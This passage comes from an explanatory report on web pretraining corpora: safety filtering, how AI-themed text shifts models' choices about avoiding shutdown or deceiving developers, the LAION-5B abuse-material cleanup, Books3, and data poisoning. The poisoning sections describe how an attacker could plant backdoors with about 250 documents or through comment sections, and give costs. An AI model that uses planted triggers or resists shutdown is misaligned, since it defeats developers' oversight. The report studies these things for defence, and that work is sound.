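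O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with harmless biology questions related to weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance when they could not see the answer choices side by side, and they showed no apparent loss on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to teach the missing material back. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. But they could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, so the filter offers little protection if a model can search the web.

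Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) asked whether stories and articles about misbehaving AI make models misbehave. They trained models of the same size on the same amount of DCLM text and varied only the text about AI. The added documents were synthetic and made up about 1% of the training data. They then tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them "misaligned", such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving the developers.

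| Change to the training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last row is the most convincing result because the effect carried over to scenarios that the documents did not cover. The effect also persisted after post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest answers, the unchanged model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. They had no effect on scenarios outside the documents, and after post-training the model trained on them behaved better than the unchanged one. The tests also used two-choice questions,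 which are very different from observing an AI system at work.

### When a finding holds on only one corpus

Both safety results rely on DCLM text, and Tice and colleagues used the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* as their baseline, so the two studies are less independent than they look. Either result might depend on something particular to DCLM, such as how much biology or science fiction its filter left in.

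Li and colleagues give a clear example of such dependence. They replaced a third of the web text in several corpora with material usually considered better, including Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. The score rose by 2.2 points for C4 and 1.4 for RefinedWeb, but fell by 1.2 for DCLM-Baseline. These differences are small, but the pattern also holds on the wider set of tests. Teams using only C4 or only DCLM-Baseline would therefore have given opposite advice about adding these sources. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that even within DCLM's pool, the best filter changes with the amount of computing power.

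Results also depend on the choice of tests. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* compared two unfiltered corpora and found that training on the one with word frequencies closer to the test's gave the higher score on every test but one, where the two nearly tied. So a method can appear to improve a model in general when it has mainly made the training text's vocabulary more like the test's.

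The best way to guard against a finding that depends on one corpus's filter is to repeat the experiment on a second corpus with a different filter and report both results, even if they disagree. For example, an experiment on DCLM could be repeated on FineWeb. Both come from Common Crawl, though, so a finding that might depend on the crawl itself needs to be tested on text from another source, such as Common Corpus.

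Testing a change to a dataset on two corpora is cheap for small models. Comparing the changed and unchanged versions, with three runs of each on each corpus, takes 12 runs, which cost about $5,800 in total at DCLM's 1.4-billion-parameter size. Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 H100 hours each, so 12 would cost $480,000. They couldn't afford to repeat any of their runs with a different random starting point. A single pair of runs on a second corpus would cost about $80,000, which seems reasonable for a result that developers may use to make models safer.

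Some questions can be studied much more cheaply by training a finished model a little further. Tice and colleagues found that adding the good examples only in the last 1% of training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, the models made 15.2% and 13.2% misaligned choices respectively. Someone could therefore try the method on a finished open model that was pretrained on another corpus. By proportion, training a model of this size on a billion extra tokens would take about 36 H100 hours and cost less than $100. This would not work for *Deep Ignorance*, because a finished model has already learned the material that would need to be filtered out.

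A standard corpus is still useful. If every team chose its own data, each would have to train its own baselines, and differences between corpora would obscure differences between methods. But a whole field can gradually fit its methods to one dataset, even if every team works honestly. Suppose chance moves a score by half a point between runs, and 100 teams each test a useless filter once. The best result will look about 1.25 points better than the baseline, and people will probably hear about that one. Repeating the winning run would expose the luck, but it would not expose a method that does work on DCLM but nowhere else.

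DCLM-Baseline already shows signs of being tuned to tests. Its makers chose its filter partly by test scores, and Tice and colleagues suggest this may explain some of the two to four points their models lost on general tests, since almost any added text would make the data less suited to those tests. A sensible compromise is to search for promising methods on the standard corpus and confirm them on a second. Reviewers and funders could require the second corpus for any result that developers are likely to adopt, but not for exploratory work.

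## Correcting a shared corpus and limiting planted text

When audits or experiments find faults in a shared corpus, someone has to repair them. The best-documented repair is that of LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion image links with captions that the German non-profit LAION drew from Common Crawl and released in 2022. Before the repair, other people already had copies of the dataset and companies had trained models on it. The maintainers of any popular text corpus could face the same problem.

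### What Stanford found in LAION-5B

In August 2022 someone told Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset, that an entry seemed to describe child abuse. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023), one of the dataset's engineers replied seven months later that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway. A tip about another suspicious caption later reached David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, who was already studying the problem.

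American law bars most institutions from viewing child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even to confirm what it is. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) therefore relied largely on hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. Ordinary hashes match only exact copies, while perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also match slightly altered images. Thiel started with links that LAION's classifier had marked as unsafe and checked them against databases of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff are allowed to view such material, confirmed the matches, and Thiel then looked for similar images elsewhere in the dataset.

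The search found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them. The validated entries made up about one in 5.8 million, so a person reading random samples would almost certainly have missed them. Thiel considered the count a significant underestimate because the databases are incomplete, many links no longer worked, and the classifier that narrowed the search makes mistakes.

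### The withdrawal and the cleaned release

LAION took the dataset offline on December 19, 2023, along with an older one, LAION-400M. In its notice, LAION (2023) said that European data protection law required the immediate deletion of the abuse material. It had learned of the findings from Bloomberg only a day before publication, and complained that Stanford had known for weeks or months. The complaint seems fair, because security researchers normally warn a maintainer before publishing so that a fix is ready by then.

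The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, took eight months. According to LAION (2024), the team compared the dataset with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian center and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, plus a list from Thiel. Nobody at LAION had to open a suspect link, because the team had already computed a hash for every original image in March 2023 to stop outsiders from swapping in false images.

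The comparison matched 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008. (The counts for the separate lists add up to 2,861, presumably because some links were on more than one.) LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, since many of the links are probably dead. But that bound covers only images that the child protection groups already knew about, because an abuse image that nobody has reported has no hash to match.

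Publishing a corrected version also risked giving offenders a list of the removed links, because anyone could compare it with the old version, as 404 Media had pointed out. LAION therefore removed far more entries than it needed to. One release leaves out about 65 million entries that both a classifier and a keyword filter flagged as suspicious, and a stricter release leaves out 176 million, including most sexual images. Even in the smaller deletion, the 2,236 links make up only about one entry in 29,000. People with an old copy can delete everything missing from the new one without learning which entries were illegal.

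### Copies, derived datasets and finished models

LAION could not recall the copies that others had made. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that an open dataset is hard to clean when no central authority hosts the images. Thiel began the project hoping to remove the abuse material from such datasets, but came to think that LAION's "kind of just need to be scratched".

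Earlier withdrawals had also been incomplete. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) describes three image collections that researchers used hundreds of times in published papers in the months after their retraction. Use seems to fall eventually. Earlier researchers had found 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub still using one of the three, a collection of celebrity faces called MS-Celeb-1M, after its withdrawal. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four in December 2022, though such counts don't include private use.

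Derived and overlapping datasets need their own repairs. Hong and colleagues note that CommonPool, the captioned-image collection in which auditors found résumés and passports, overlaps substantially with LAION-5B because both come from Common Crawl. Deleting a link from one dataset leaves it in the other. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) gives the example of PLIP, a model whose developers took 32,000 images from LAION-5B without filtering rigorously for abuse material. It is unknown whether those images included any such material, and without a record of where PLIP's data came from, its users would have had no reason to ask.

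The models were the hardest part to correct. Thiel's report recommended that hosts stop distributing image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible. But Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older and lightly filtered generator, stayed on Hugging Face until August 29, 2024, the day before the cleaned dataset appeared. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway, which removed the model, called the removal a "planned deprecation". Removing it from one site did not delete the copies people had already downloaded. In a case study that November, Partnership on AI (2024) reported that models built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular way to generate abuse images in the online communities that trade them.

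Retraining on corrected data might not have helped much either. Thiel's report acknowledges that an image model can combine what it has learned about sexual activity with what it has learned about children, even if its training data contained no abuse images. Removing 2,236 links would leave that ability largely in place. LAION's stricter release, which leaves out most of the sexual images, would probably do more to reduce it.

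### Books3

Removing Books3 from the Pile was technically much simpler. Books3 was the plain text of about 197,000 books, many under copyright, which a developer had taken from a pirate library in 2020. It made up 12% of the Pile by weight. In August 2023 its main host took it down after a complaint from Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, and Hugging Face disabled its own copy. Every document in the Pile carries the name of the component it came from, so anyone with a full copy can delete Books3 with a short script.

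Even so, Books3 kept circulating on file-sharing networks. Meta had already trained its first Llama model on it, and RedPajama, the open imitation of Llama's data, also included it and had to remove it separately. The removal also made earlier research harder to reproduce. Researchers had trained many models on the full Pile, and repeating one of those experiments without Books3 changes about an eighth of the data.

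### Steps in a repair

These cases suggest that a maintainer should give every release a version number and a record of what changed. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) gives the example of Iris, a small set of flower measurements widely used to test classification methods. People discovered only after years of use that several versions with different measurements were in circulation. Researchers need old versions to repeat experiments, but the maintainer should clearly mark them as superseded and withdraw any that contain illegal material.

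The maintainer should also list the removals in a form that software can apply, such as document identifiers or hashes, because the builders of derived corpora have to make the same deletions. If the removed material is dangerous or private, the maintainer should hide its entries among harmless ones, as LAION does. The maintainer then needs to tell existing users about the change, since a warning on the download page reaches only new ones. LAION now asks anyone who downloads a cleaned version for their affiliation, which should make it easier to contact them next time.

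Developers then have to decide whether to retrain. For a model the size of AI2's largest Olmo 3, repeating the training would cost nearly $3 million in chip time, so few will do it for a minor fault. For a fault like Common Crawl's truncated pages, developers can reasonably correct the corpus and wait for the next model. Illegal material, or a harmful behavior that later training does not remove, is a good reason to withdraw the model at once. Regulators may also force the decision. By 404 Media's count in 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission had required the deletion of models in five cases involving improperly obtained data.

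### Deliberately planted text

The faults described so far were accidents, but because anyone can publish on the web, someone could also plant material there deliberately, hoping that a model will learn from it. Researchers call this data poisoning. Some research on data poisoning concerns backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only when a model's input contains a particular trigger. A backdoor is hard to find because the model behaves normally in ordinary tests.

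Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that outsiders could change the contents of real datasets. In datasets made of links, such as LAION's, the image at an address can change after the maintainer has checked it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that for $1,000 an outsider could have controlled enough of LAION-400M to affect a model trained on it. In a simulation on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 of the 400 million images and made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. A periodic snapshot of Wikipedia can also preserve a malicious edit that editors soon reverse. The researchers estimated that this could affect 6.5% of English articles if nothing else prevented it, although limits on editing would probably keep the figure lower.

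*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the extra clean text in a larger corpus dilutes the effect of planted text. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest models. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double their standard amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the data and trained each combination three times. The planted documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase, a behavior chosen to be harmless and easy to measure.

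Planting 100 documents failed, but planting 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for the largest models would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

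This is strong evidence against dilution as a defense, but the experiment was narrow. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and a more complicated one may need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not put these models through post-training, and in a related experiment with a different behavior, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Current open models also train on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, roughly 60 to 150 times as many as the largest model in the study, so we can only guess that 250 documents would still be enough.

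### Whether planted text gets in, and whether it lasts

Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data, but a real attacker would first have to get documents through the crawl and the filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text in public comment sections would survive that process. They replaced comments in saved Common Crawl pages rather than posting anything on real websites.

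Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the replacement comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for Dolma 3, so about 0.13% of attempts would succeed. Getting 250 documents into a corpus would therefore require attempting a few hundred thousand pages, which they think automated posting could manage. The filters make many more attempts necessary because they discard most pages of this kind, but they don't detect planted text, and pages with the original comments passed only slightly more often. The same analysis found that advertisements are not a practical way to plant text, because Common Crawl doesn't save their text. The 0.13% estimate covers one set of filters and may be too high, since some websites block automated comments.

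The evidence is mixed on whether the effects of planted text survive post-training. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favored one company over a rival. When this text made up 0.1% of the tokens, the largest base model preferred the favored company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After clean post-training, the gap shrank from 19 points to under 3, and larger models generally kept less of the effect. However, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 4 billion parameters and found that a harmful behavior planted in pretraining survived clean post-training and was stronger in larger models. The two teams planted different kinds of behavior, which may explain the disagreement. Both tested models far smaller than the leading ones, but developers should not count on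 post-training to remove planted behavior.

After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six image datasets published hashes so that users could reject changed images. Checking hashes can also discard a lot of data. For one older collection, 2.9 million images were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, presumably mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the others. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues estimated that allowing a day for corrections instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Common Crawl is harder to protect because it has no trusted original to compare with and no editors to reverse bad changes.

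Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the main text of a page and treating pages as riskier if new comments appear between crawls. Reading random samples will not help much. If a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 planted ones, an auditor would have to read about 12 million to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### One target or many entrances

A shared corpus gives an attacker a single target, and a successful attack reaches every developer who trains on it. If the corpus is open, the attacker can also study the filters in advance. But defenders can put all their checks in one place. Souly and colleagues also point out that the attacker has to commit to the planted documents first, while defenders can inspect the data and the trained model afterwards. With an open corpus, outsiders can do this too. If one developer discovers a backdoor, others can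 search the same data for its source and publish a removal list.

Splitting the data among many corpora limits how far one attack reaches, but does not necessarily reduce the total harm. Suppose ten developers each train a model on a shared corpus, and the chance that someone successfully plants harmful text in it is 1%. The average number of compromised models is 0.1. Ten separate corpora with a 1% chance each give the same average, though all ten models are very unlikely to be compromised together. If smaller teams check their data less carefully and the chance rises to 3%, the average triples to 0.3. Separation still helps a user who relies on one model to check another. The harm may be greatest in smaller languages, where planted text can make up a larger share of what is available and fewer people can spot it.

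Keeping corpora separate also fails to limit planted text if they copy the same websites. Graf and colleagues report that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and 100% of those in DCLM and FineWeb. A planted comment could enter all three unless a corpus's filters or crawl dates excluded it. DCLM's pool stops before 2023, so it cannot contain text planted later.

The best place for checks is therefore upstream, where several corpora still share the same pages and software. For instance, Dolma 3 and DCLM use the same program to extract text, so an option in that program to separate comments from articles could help the builders of both. Developers could also wait a few months before training on new crawls. This would give outsiders time to report problems, though the text would be slightly older.

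## Checking whether two corpora are really different

A developer who wants a second corpus as a safeguard against faults in the first needs to know how different the two are. The easiest check is to read the documentation. An auditor can then measure how many pages the corpora share, train a classifier to tell them apart, and train small models on each corpus and test them on the other. Two corpora can look very different on one of these tests and nearly the same on another.

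### Declared sources and crawl dates

Documentation can show within minutes that two corpora overlap. FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb, so a model trained on one is a poor check on a model trained on the other. RedPajama uses C4 as a source, and Elazar and colleagues found that half of RedPajama's unique documents came from C4. Documentation can also show that two corpora were filtered by the same rules. Li and colleagues used RefinedWeb's rule-based filters to build DCLM-Baseline, so a mistake in those rules could affect both corpora even where their pages differ.

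Crawl dates are easy to compare, but different dates don't guarantee different text, because the crawler returns to many of the same sites. C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019 and Dolma's web text comes from crawls between 2020 and mid-2023, yet an article from 2015 may be in both.

### Shared addresses and near-copies

Comparing web addresses is easy because most corpora list one for each document. The percentage of shared addresses depends on which corpus it is measured against. *FinGPT* (2023), the report on a family of Finnish models, compared two Finnish selections from Common Crawl. The larger one contained 65% of the smaller one's addresses, while the smaller one contained 29% of the larger one's. A shared address doesn't guarantee identical text, since pages change and projects extract text from them differently. Still, *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*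 (2026) found that in seven pairs of South Slavic corpora, the share of common addresses gave a rough estimate of the share of common texts.

Searching for identical text can miss nearly all the overlap between two corpora. Google built mC4, the multilingual successor to C4, from a larger set of web crawls that included C4's source. Yet Elazar and colleagues found that exact copies of C4 documents made up only 0.04% of mC4's English part, probably because of formatting differences.

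Auditors therefore look for near-copies. Software splits each document into short overlapping pieces and calculates the Jaccard similarity of two documents, which is the number of distinct pieces they share divided by the number of distinct pieces in either:

*J*(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take far too long. A method called MinHash instead reduces each document to a short list of numbers, chosen so that the chance of two documents matching on any one number equals their similarity, *J*. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) used 112 numbers in 14 groups of eight, and compared two documents only if they matched on at least one whole group. The chance of such a match is 1 − (1 − *J*⁸)¹⁴, or about 92% for documents with a similarity of 0.8 and 5% for a similarity of 0.5.

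Removing near-copies from seven Arabic corpora cut the total by 41%, from 300.9 billion tokens to 177.8 billion. Some of the copies may have been within a single corpus, and one of the seven, CulturaX, was partly made from mC4. For English, *Zyda-2* (Tokpanov, Glorioso and colleagues, 2024) compared DCLM-Baseline, a version of FineWeb-Edu, Dolma's web text and an earlier corpus by the same team. Removing near-copies across the four cut the tokens by only about 11%. The English comparison used a stricter threshold, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but English also has far more pages to choose from. In a language with less text, separate teams probably keep many of the same pages.

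A full search for near-copies can take more compute than training a small classifier. To reduce the work, the auditor should sample one corpus and search the whole of the other. Sampling both corpora badly underestimates the overlap. If two equally large corpora share 30% of their documents and the auditor takes 1% of each, a shared document in one sample has only a 1% chance of having its copy in the other, so the measured overlap would be about 0.3%.

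### Training a classifier to tell corpora apart

Corpora with few pages in common may still contain the same kind of text. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) tested how alike corpora are by training a classifier to predict which one a document came from. They call the statistical pattern that makes this possible a fingerprint.

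Their classifier was a language model with 160 million parameters. They trained it on 160 million tokens from each corpus and tested it on 8,192 unseen documents from each. It identified the source of C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb documents 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With only C4 and FineWeb to choose from, it scored 87.4%. Two machine learning researchers studied examples from these two corpora and then sorted 50 unlabeled documents from each. They averaged 63%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

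To find out what the classifier had picked up, Mansour and Heckel used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rewrite the documents, then trained new classifiers on the rewritten text. They also removed line breaks, list markers and other formatting with software, and tried a simpler method that counts words and ignores their order.

| Text from C4 and FineWeb | Accuracy (50% by chance) |
|---|---|
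| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence, keeping the format | 83.2% |
| Rewritten more freely | 79.5% |
| Original wording, formatting removed | 72.4% |
| Rewritten with as little formatting as possible | 66.0% |
| Original, word counts only | 63.5% |

Removing the formatting cut the classifier's lead over chance from 37 percentage points to 22, so formatting accounts for perhaps two fifths of the signal. The rest comes from vocabulary and subject matter. The method also works on different material. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) reports 94.2% accuracy on three collections of chatbot conversations.

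These results are good evidence against the claim that similar pipelines produce identical data. They are much weaker evidence that two corpora have different faults, as some of the pairs show:

- The classifier told DCLM-Baseline from RefinedWeb 99% of the time, even though both use the same filtering rules. Mansour and Heckel point to DCLM's extraction software, which often puts blank lines between sentences.
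- It told FineWeb from FineWeb-Edu 78% of the time, even though every document in FineWeb-Edu is also in FineWeb.
- C4 and Dolma's web text were the hardest pair to tell apart, at 69%, although their crawl dates don't overlap. Both use the text that Common Crawl extracts, which may be part of the reason.

A classifier can tell two corpora apart by formatting, such as line breaks, even when both contain the same false statements. High accuracy therefore shows only that the corpora differ in some way, and the auditor has to find out how. Low accuracy from a good classifier is more informative, because it suggests that the corpora are similar in both style and content.

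### Testing models on each other's corpora

Training a small model on one corpus and testing it on another shows how much the difference between them matters for learning. Mansour and Heckel trained seven 160-million-parameter models, each on 3.2 billion tokens from a different corpus, and an eighth on 3.2 billion tokens drawn equally from all seven. Judging by DCLM's costs, each model would take about four H100 hours to train, or $8.

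They compared the models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the *n* tokens that actually occur the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A perplexity of 30 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The table gives the results for five of the corpora and for Paloma, a test set that ranges from Twitter posts to academic papers.

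| Tested on | Trained on C4 | FineWeb | RefinedWeb | DCLM-Baseline | FineWeb-Edu | Mixture of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 30.5 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 41.2 | 43.5 | 32.8 |
| FineWeb | 39.2 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 41.4 | 45.1 | 34.8 |
| RefinedWeb | 46.1 | 38.9 | 35.1 | 46.2 | 51.9 | 37.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 54.8 | 53.1 | 45.4 | 32.3 | 57.2 | 33.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 31.4 | 28.9 | 29.5 | 28.9 | 23.7 | 26.4 |
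| Paloma | 55.9 | 54.3 | 47.6 | 42.2 | 66.3 | 41.2 |

Only figures in the same row are comparable, because some text is easier to predict than other text. On each corpus, the model trained on it had the lowest perplexity, but the gaps vary a lot. On FineWeb text, the RefinedWeb model's perplexity was only 2% higher than the FineWeb model's, although a classifier can tell these corpora apart 75% of the time. On DCLM-Baseline text, the C4 model's perplexity was 70% higher than the DCLM model's. Part of that gap is probably due to formatting again, since C4 has few blank lines between sentences.

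The mixture came second on all seven corpora and first on Paloma and a set of Wikipedia articles. Its lead over DCLM-Baseline on Paloma was small, at 41.2 to 42.2. Mixing corpora therefore seems to help a model predict varied text. But a model scores better on perplexity by predicting whatever the text contains, including its errors, so perplexity can't show whether two models have learned the same mistakes.

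### The corpus's mark on a model's writing

The features that distinguish corpora also appear in the text that models generate. Mansour and Heckel took three public base models, trained on RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu respectively, and prompted each with a single token to generate 8,192 texts. They then classified these texts with a classifier trained only on the original corpora. It identified the right corpus for 89.2% of the generated texts, compared with 89.8% of original documents.

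Post-training weakened the effect without removing it. In a test with only the RefinedWeb and DCLM models, accuracy was 97.4% for the base models and 89.1% for versions trained to follow instructions. The method also gave rough estimates of the proportions in which developers had mixed their sources. Mansour and Heckel found the answers of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 unusually hard to tell apart. These results are strong evidence that models pick up a corpus's style and subject matter, but Mansour and Heckel did not check whether the models' answers were true.

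### What every Common Crawl corpus inherits

A filter can only choose among pages that the crawler has fetched. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), who work at Common Crawl, describe in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* how it chooses which pages to fetch. Each month, it draws up a list from a database of known addresses. It ranks them by harmonic centrality, a score that is high for sites that many others can reach through few links. It also limits how many pages it fetches from each site.

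Paris and colleagues estimated how much this process returns to the same places. They modeled the domains available to the crawler as a permanent core, which every crawl includes, and a shell of domains that come and go. The expected share of one crawl's domains that appear again *t* crawls later is

κ + (1 − κ) *c* α*ᵗ*

where κ is the core's share of the available domains, *c* is the share of the shell that each crawl covers, and α is the share of the shell that survives from one crawl to the next. As *t* grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and only the core is left. For the crawls of 2020 to 2025, κ came out at about 0.4, and a separate fit to the growing total of distinct domains gave about the same figure. The model is a simplification, since no website is truly permanent. But it suggests that corpora built from crawls years apart will still draw on many of the same sites, unless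 their filters remove them.

Two crawls can contain different pages from the same website, because Common Crawl's crawler visits pages less and less often if they rarely change (Common Crawl, 2026).

Corpora derived from Common Crawl also inherit the crawler's gaps. The Mozilla Foundation's warnings about the dominance of English and about large sites that block the crawler apply to all of them. Some of these gaps are easy to check. Common Crawl publishes a list of the legal opt-out requests it has received, and Hugging Face describes an index of the April 2026 crawl that anyone can query from a laptop.

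A separate crawl gives some idea of what the usual corpora lack. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) processed 26 crawls of German academic websites and searched for near-copies in three other corpora of German text, two of them derived from Common Crawl. It found no candidate match for 88% of its German documents. Common Crawl may have fetched many of these pages before the other corpora's filters removed them, but they would still be new text for a developer who uses those corpora.

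### Shared documents or shared domains

Suppose two corpora each contain a million documents from 1,000 domains, and they share 300,000 documents and 900 domains. They have 30% of their documents in common but 90% of their domains. (Their Jaccard similarity by document is 300,000 divided by 1.7 million, or 18%, so an auditor should always state which measure a figure uses.)

If a fault is confined to a single page, such as a leaked password or a copied test question, and that page is a random document from one corpus, there is a 30% chance that the other corpus contains it too. A fault that runs through a whole website is more likely to be in both, because the corpora have 90% of their websites in common. If a medical site gives the wrong dose of a drug on every page, both corpora will probably include the error even if they share no pages from that site.

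The domain figure can still mislead because websites vary enormously in size. The 100 unshared domains could hold almost none of a corpus's documents or as many as 70% of them, so the auditor should also report what share of documents comes from shared domains.

Neither figure shows what both corpora are missing. If Common Crawl never reached the site with the correct dose, both corpora will lack it, however few documents or domains they share. To find such gaps, the auditor needs a list of sources the corpora should include, compiled without using Common Crawl. The German academic crawl started from such a list, made up of the websites of about 150 institutions entitled to award doctorates.

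## What common quality filters keep and remove

Common Crawl fetches far more text than most derived corpora keep. DCLM-Baseline contains 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens in DataComp-LM's pool, or about 1.6%. Quality filters remove most of the rest, though some of it is duplicates. Two corpora with similar filters will therefore lack many of the same pages.

### The inherited rules

Many projects start with rules that DeepMind wrote for MassiveWeb, the web corpus behind its 2021 model Gopher. The rules check only surface features of a page. A page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, an average word length of three to ten characters, and letters in at least 80% of its words. It must contain at least two occurrences of words from a list of eight common English "stop words", such as "the", "of" and "with". Further rules drop a page if too many of its lines, paragraphs or short runs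 of words repeat.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto of Stanford University applied several filters to a random sample of about 670 million tokens from DataComp-LM's pool.

| Filter | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|
| Stop-word rule only | 50.4% |
| Repetition rules only | 45.3% |
| English pages only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb's rules, which include all of the above | 13% |
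| Full DCLM-Baseline pipeline | 2.1% |

Most of the sample is not in English, so the stop-word rule probably acts mainly as a second filter for language. The last row adds deduplication and a classifier to RefinedWeb's rules.

Surface rules take little compute and anyone can read them, but they can remove useful pages that look like junk. A page of computer code, for example, repeats many short lines, contains few stop words, and is full of symbols. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, measures this effect in the data for a model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection sorted its web pages into mathematics, code, other science and engineering, and general text, then wrote separate rules for each group. The standard MassiveWeb rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each of the finished technical collections. That is about 1.8 trillion tokens,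 or 13% of the distinct text in Beam's training mixture.

Reflection's test counted tokens but did not measure how much a model gains from them. *Nemotron-CC*, which describes NVIDIA's corpus of the same name, provides some evidence about that gain. Su, Kong and colleagues stopped applying such filtering rules to pages that their classifiers had scored highly. They kept more text, and the models trained on it were no less accurate.

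### How a classifier chooses pages

After the rules, most recent projects use a trained classifier. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Choose a small set of "good" documents, such as encyclopedia articles or answers to questions.
2. Convert these documents, and an equal number of ordinary web pages, into lists of numbers that represent their content.
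3. Train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart.
4. Score every page in the corpus by how likely the classifier considers it to belong to the good group.
5. Keep the pages with the highest scores, for example the top tenth.

If documents of a certain kind make up a share *g* of the good examples and a share *w* of ordinary web pages, an ideal classifier gives them the score

*s* = *g* / (*g* + *w*).

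Suppose news articles make up 20% of the good examples and 10% of the web, while chemistry tutorials make up 1% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web. News articles score 0.67 and chemistry tutorials 0.91. The tutorials rank higher even though news is 20 times as common among the good examples, because a page's score depends as much on how rare similar pages are on the web as on how common they are among the good examples.

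Nait Saada and colleagues used five sets of good examples to filter RedPajama-V2, a large, lightly filtered web corpus, and trained 350-million-parameter models on the results. Stricter filters generally led to better scores on a school science test. If scores rose because the filtered text resembled the good examples, the models should also have become better at predicting those examples. They did so only when the good examples came from the science test itself. With the other four sets, prediction eventually got worse as the filter became stricter, and with two of them it ended up worse than with no filter.

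Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the classifier helps mainly by discarding bad text. In some cases, the web pages it kept were better training data than the good examples. The models were small and most of the experiments used a single test, so the result may not hold for every kind of skill. But it suggests that a project can choose its good examples without much care and still raise its scores, since many choices will remove the same spam. It is therefore hard to tell from the scores which useful pages the filter also removed.

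### What three corpora count as good

| Corpus | Good examples | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | Answers to instructions from a collection called OpenHermes, and explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" | One classifier based on words and short phrases |
| FineWeb-Edu | Web pages that a language model rated highly for educational value | A small classifier trained to imitate the ratings |
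| Nemotron-CC | Those used for DCLM-Baseline, plus pages rated for educational value | Several classifiers combined |

These choices favor different pages. A chatty forum answer about why bread rises resembles DCLM's examples, while a lesson plan on yeast is closer to FineWeb-Edu's. According to Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, FineWeb-Edu beat all other open web datasets on several educational tests, including MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in many subjects, roughly as one would expect from a filter that selects educational pages. But among the five single-corpus models that Mansour and Heckel compared, the one trained on FineWeb-Edu was the worst at predicting varied text.

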